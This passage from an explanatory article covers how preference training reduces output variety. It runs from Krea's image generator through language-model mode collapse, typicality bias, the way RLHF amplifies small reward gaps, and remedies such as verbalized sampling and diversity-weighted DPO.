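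Lee and colleagues trained the expander with reinforcement learning, rewarding descriptions that led to good pictures and stayed faithful to the request. They found that an expander can settle on a single style that reliably scores well. To prevent this, they had it write several descriptions for the same prompt and gave it a further reward when the resulting pictures differed. They measured the difference with DINOv3, a model that turns each picture into a list of numbers, and counted pictures as varied when their lists were far apart.

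They then tried gradually reducing this reward's weight, hoping the expander's output would stay varied. The variety quickly disappeared once the weight became too small, so they kept the reward on throughout training.

The result suggests that a company's good taste is not enough to prevent sameness. Krea's developers set out to make a varied model and still needed a reward to counteract its other rewards. Unlike the usual RLHF penalty, this reward targets variety itself, but it measures only how different the pictures look, so four strange colour schemes might score as well as four thoughtful interpretations of the scene.

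Krea now also asks users to supply some of the taste. Its product post, *What Is Krea 2?*, criticises most image models for tending to give people something "polished, safe, and nice". Krea lets users upload pictures to copy their style, mix several styles, adjust their strength and choose how much a set of images should vary. The same post describes the company's aim as "unopinionated" tools, a year after its partner had advertised the earlier model as opinionated. The two aims conflict less than the words suggest, because the hand-picked images and the staff's choices still determine what a user gets without a reference picture.

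### Staff taste and public taste

Replacing a crowd with a company's employees makes the taste more coherent but also gives a few people great influence over what others see. Someone who loves glossy fantasy art may find Krea's taste as restrictive as another person finds HPSv3's. Users have no say in who the employees are, but they can choose another generator. If many companies offered models that reflected clearly different tastes, and users could tell how they differed, people could pick a model as they pick a magazine. That would come close to giving each group its own model, without a developer having to work out who belongs to which group.

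Krea's accounts also describe its own products. The technical report doesn't include a test in which outside raters replace the in-house ones, so readers can't tell from it how much the staff's choices contributed. Although Krea distrusts pooled aesthetic taste, Lee and colleagues cite the model's place in the top ten of Artificial Analysis's text-to-image leaderboard, which is based on public votes, as evidence of its quality.

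### The case for a polished default

Guo and colleagues accept that an average human preference exists in the statistical sense. A generator has to fill in whatever a prompt leaves out, and if it knows nothing about the user, the style most people like is a reasonable guess. A shop that needs 5,000 catalogue photographs wants clean lighting, and someone making a birthday card probably does too. In earlier tests, people choosing between pictures preferred those selected by a general reward model far more often than not.

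The 300 prompts also can't be used to estimate how often people want blur or gloom, because every rewritten prompt asked for faults. If such requests are rare, a developer might accept some failures on them to get better pictures for other requests.

Nano Banana's ordinary pictures scored 12.1, about the same as Flux Dev's, yet it produced the requested faults 99% of the time. A generator can evidently produce polished pictures by default and still make an ugly one when asked, so an attractive default does not require DanceFlux's behaviour. Google does not disclose how it trained Nano Banana, so the model's success can't be credited to a particular kind of preference data.

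Guo and colleagues object mainly to a general preference overriding an explicit request. They compare it to a machine that sorts pineapples by the most popular flavour and throws away the sour one a customer ordered. On the poster, they ask developers to recruit more varied raters, disclose what their models optimise and let users control how strongly the general preference applies. They also warn of a feedback loop that their experiments do not test: polished pictures fill the internet, people get used to them, and the next round of preference data becomes narrower still.

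Negative guidance, which steers a generator away from qualities the user lists, is a partial remedy for existing models. Guo and colleagues found that it could make FLUX.1 Krea produce the requested faults, sometimes more successfully than Nano Banana did. But it needed careful adjustment, and few casual users will learn to list beauty as a quality to avoid.

Recent commercial models combine a broad default with some room for narrower taste. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (3 December 2026) advertises the new generator's rise of 14 places in third-party rankings. Companies can also pay for a licence to fine-tune the model on their own visual style, while other users get the version that did well in the rankings. Krea's newer model, Krea 3, edits existing pictures, and Krea promotes it as changing only what the user asks.

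## Why language models trained on preferences give similar answers

Language models tend to give familiar answers, even when a request allows almost any answer. Researchers call this mode collapse. Training on preferences is one of several possible causes, but the evidence suggests that much of the variety disappears before that training begins.

### Fifty answers from each model

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 26,070 requests from a public log of chatbot conversations, choosing ones that had no single right answer. More than half asked for creative content. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. Their main results cover 25 of the models.

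To compare the answers, the researchers turned each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how closely two lists matched. Identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases when asked to advertise a phone case. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

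The comparison with unrelated requests makes the repetition look worse than it is. Two descriptions of a phone case share a subject, a language and usually a length, so they will score well above 0.2 even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat ideas, but answers often score high only because they respond to the same request.

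The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers formed two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models. It found a river in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%, and many other comparisons appeared occasionally. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tested.

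People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating a common human metaphor. To test this, researchers would need people's answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers from crowd workers, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Later tests used 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both newer than any model in the 2025 study. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, and 80.5% of the metaphors about time included a river. The newer models therefore also seem to give similar answers, though the tests do not cover the leading models of late 2026.

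### Twenty-five opinions of each answer

Jiang and colleagues also asked people to judge alternative answers to the same request, collecting 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 choices between the two answers in each of 500 pairs. Most preference datasets have only a few judgments per item, too few to distinguish an answer that everyone finds fairly good from one that divides people. Raters in this study often disagreed about which of two answers was better, and sometimes split almost evenly.

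The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models and four LLM judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the answers. All three measures matched the human averages less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when raters disagreed.

Some of that drop is unavoidable, because any judge will find it harder to rank answers that all average about 4 than answers whose averages run from 2 to 5. If individual ratings typically vary by one point, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2, so a gap of 0.1 between two answers may be due to chance. A fairer test would measure how well half of the raters predict the other half's averages on the same answers, and judge the models against that standard.

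Jiang and colleagues are still right to worry about reward models that give different scores to answers people like equally, because training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in what the language model writes.

### How training magnifies a small lead

Suppose a model is equally likely to give the library-book story a happy or a sad ending, and the reward model scores the happy one 0.3 points higher, meaning that about 57% of raters prefer it. The optimal model under RLHF multiplies each ending's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the ending's score and β is the penalty strength. If β is 0.1, the odds of the happy ending rise by a factor of exp(3), or about 20, and the model writes it 95% of the time.

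Raters who split 57 to 43 have therefore produced a model that almost never writes the sad ending. The reward model scored the endings correctly, but training pushes the generator towards the higher score, and a weak penalty does little to prevent this.

GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the training objective causes the loss of variety, whichever algorithm developers use. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to maximising average reward, which pushes a model towards a few outcomes even when others are about as good. The KL penalty counteracts this pressure but doesn't remove it, so developers have to tune it carefully.

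Both papers propose changing the reward. GX-Chen et al. rescale it so that the ideal generator gives substantial probability to every kind of high-scoring output. The other paper divides an outcome's reward by its current probability, so a common outcome gets a smaller reward than a rare one of the same quality.

### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters consistently favour familiar text, and they call the resulting tilt in preference data typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have seen before or can process easily. The consistency matters because a model could still seem varied overall if raters slightly preferred different kinds of story for different prompts.

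The researchers tested whether people favour more typical answers using HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated chatbot answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability it got from a base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't been trained as an assistant. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to see whether the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

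More typical answers were more likely to be rated more helpful. The estimated strength of this bias, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical had 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of being rated more helpful. In four other datasets, the base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability, usually in 54% to 62% of pairs, although GPT-4 had supplied the labels in one of them.

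Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both easier to predict and more helpful, in which case α partly measures good writing. HelpSteer also consists of chatbot answers, and readers may judge fiction differently. When lay readers and MFA writers compared imitations of famous authors, only the MFA writers minded typical chatbot prose. Reddit's voters liked stories with a twist.

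The effect of the bias on a trained model follows from the formula for the best generator. Zhang and colleagues split the reward into true quality and a bonus for typical text:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log π_ref(y|x)

Here π_ref(y|x) is again the starting model's probability of writing the text. Putting this reward into the formula gives:

trained probability ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp( (r_true + α × log π_ref(y|x)) / β )

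The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". Since exp(α × log π_ref / β) equals π_ref raised to the power α/β, this simplifies to:

trained probability ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true / β)

When two endings are equally good, the last factor is the same for both and cancels out. In that case, training raises their original probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them to add up to one.

With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power is 6.7. If the starting model chooses a happy ending 60% of the time and an equally good sad one 40% of the time, the odds of a happy ending are 1.5 to 1. Raising 1.5 to the power 6.7 gives about 15, so the trained model chooses the happy ending about 94% of the time. With a stronger penalty, β at 0.5, it would choose the happy ending only about 70% of the time.

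Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole text. The two are the same only for an ending one token long. If both endings in the example are 100 tokens long, the power falls from 6.7 to about 1.06, and the more likely ending's probability rises only from 60% to 61%.

The bias could still change which kinds of ending a model writes, because conventional prose is more predictable at every token. Suppose happy endings make up 60% of the starting model's output and have an average log-probability per token 0.3 higher than sad ones. The typicality bonus then multiplies the odds of a happy ending by exp(0.57 × 0.3 / 0.1), or about 5.5, which raises their share to 89%. The size of the effect in real stories depends on that gap in log-probability, which cannot be calculated from the estimate of α alone.

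Typicality bias might also help explain why different companies' models resemble each other. Their base models learn from much of the same public text, so the most typical answer to a request may be the same for all of them. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and training on other models' output as possible causes, but they could not identify the cause, partly because companies keep their training data secret.

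### What disappears before preference training

Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers before they use preference data. If the model's answers have already lost their variety by then, a bias in the preferences can't be the cause. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured when variety is lost in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with Tulu 3, using poems.

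| Model | Variety left after imitation | Variety left after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | 38% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | 62% | 39% |
| Tulu 3, poems | 46% | 24% |

The percentages show how much of the base model's variety in meaning remained. Imitation caused the largest loss in all three cases. DPO then removed nearly half of what was left in Tulu 3 and more than a third in Olmo 3 Instruct, but very little in Olmo 3 Think.

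The example answers probably explain part of the difference between the two Olmo models. The Think version imitated about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, while the Instruct version learned from a broader mixture. The Instruct version started from the Think version as it stood after that imitation stage, and regained some of the lost variety. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because the two sets of examples also differed in content and format. GPT models labelled some of the Instruct version's preference pairs, so human taste cannot explain all of the variety it lost during DPO.

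A model can learn to imitate examples without becoming repetitive. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four small models on people's survey answers and on programmers' solutions to coding problems. Some models began with too little variety and others with too much. Training on more human examples moved their variety closer to that of the people they were imitating. The researchers also proved that a model that matches its examples closely enough must have nearly the same variety, so it will have little variety if two chatbots wrote the examples.

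The format of a conversation may also contribute. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that the markers separating a user's message from the model's reply made answers more alike, even at settings that make output more random.

Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 stories for each prompt from r/WritingPrompts. The base model's 16 stories had about as much variety as seven completely different ones, and the finished models' stories had about as much as two or three. Yet the finished models used a wider range of words and phrases, so a user may not notice that the plot is the same.

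Preference training can also increase variety, as DPO did for *New Yorker* captions. Its effect seems to depend on how narrow the model already is and what the preference pairs reward. Existing evidence does not show how much of the loss of variety during DPO comes from typicality bias and how much from the objective's tendency to magnify any advantage one answer has over another. Researchers could separate the two by training copies of one model on preference pairs with and without typicality bias, keeping everything else the same.

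### Asking for several answers at once

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which changes only the prompt. The user asks for five stories instead of one, each with its probability, and can request answers with probabilities below 10% to get more unusual ones. The idea is that a model asked for one story gives the most typical one, but asking for a range brings out more of what the base model learned.

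In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot was asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" and wrote three times about a woman called Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method produced between 1.6 and 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. In the Tulu 3 test, it kept about two thirds of the base model's variety after DPO, compared with 24% for ordinary prompts. People also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

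| Task | One at a time | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list, which lets the model see what it has already written. Asking for probabilities as well helped more with poems and stories, but it may add nothing for simpler requests. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested questions with many short valid answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid ones when asked for as many as possible and 87% when asked for probabilities too.

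A user who needs only one story has to wait for five and pay for all of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also rated the answers somewhat lower in quality when models were asked for several, though the drop was smaller in larger models. In the larger models, a version of the method in which the model reasoned before writing raised both variety and quality.

Rewording a request can also make answers less similar. Schaeffer and colleagues told their 15 models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. Among answers whose main idea a language model could identify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not clearly increase, and twice as many answers had no identifiable main idea. The researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

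Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a trained model is used cannot solve the problem alone. They tested only one such change, turning off the reasoning a model does before it answers, and it restored almost no variety. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the gains from asking for several answers.

### Giving more weight to unusual good stories

A developer can instead change the preference training. Before they collected LiteraryTaste, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, tried this with stories from r/WritingPrompts. They made preference pairs from upvotes and measured how much each story differed from the others written for the same prompt, in meaning, style or both. They then multiplied the DPO loss for each pair by the winner's difference score, δ:

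loss = −δ × log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) )

The scores for each prompt average 1. The most typical story gets 0, so any pair it wins has no influence. If three stories score 0, 1 and 2, a pair won by the most unusual one has twice its normal influence. An unusual story that loses gets no bonus, so the method does not reward strangeness alone.

Chung and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in this way. Its stories were nearly as varied as the forum users' stories, and a reward model trained on upvotes scored them almost as highly as GPT-4o's. Given a prompt in which someone trembles after becoming king, GPT-4o wrote two almost identical stories about a new king who doubts himself and is reassured by his lover. The Llama model's stories included one about a president who cannot bring himself to take a life and another about a young bear prince facing an arranged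 marriage.

The method needs several stories per prompt. When the researchers limited the data to four stories per prompt, the reward model's scores fell, probably because too many pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 or choosing better winning stories restored the scores but lost some of the added variety.

This method and Krea's variety reward for pictures both depend on a program's measure of difference, which can miss what a reader would notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the openings and emotional arcs of stories became less varied even in a model trained with methods designed to preserve diversity.

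### Whether readers want the variety

Most of these studies measure how varied the outputs are, not whether anyone likes them better. Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate poems, stories and jokes only on how much they differed from one another. Chung and colleagues did ask about quality. Evaluators saw summaries of four stories from each of two models and chose the set with the most interesting, highest-quality story. They chose the new model's set in 68% of comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o's in 24%. In comparisons with a model trained using ordinary DPO, they chose the new model's set 50% of the time and the DPO model's 34%, a difference that could be due to chance.

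Five of the paper's authors did the evaluation. They did not know which model had produced each set, but they were studying variety and may value it more than other readers do. Summaries also leave out a story's prose, so a dull story with an unusual plot could do well.

A better test would let people use two models for several weeks without knowing which was which. Standard preference data can't replace this test, because a rater compares two works and has no reason to mark one down for resembling the last fifty the model produced. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, an LLM judge comparing pairs of stories preferred the finished Olmo models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the finished models had lost most of their variety.
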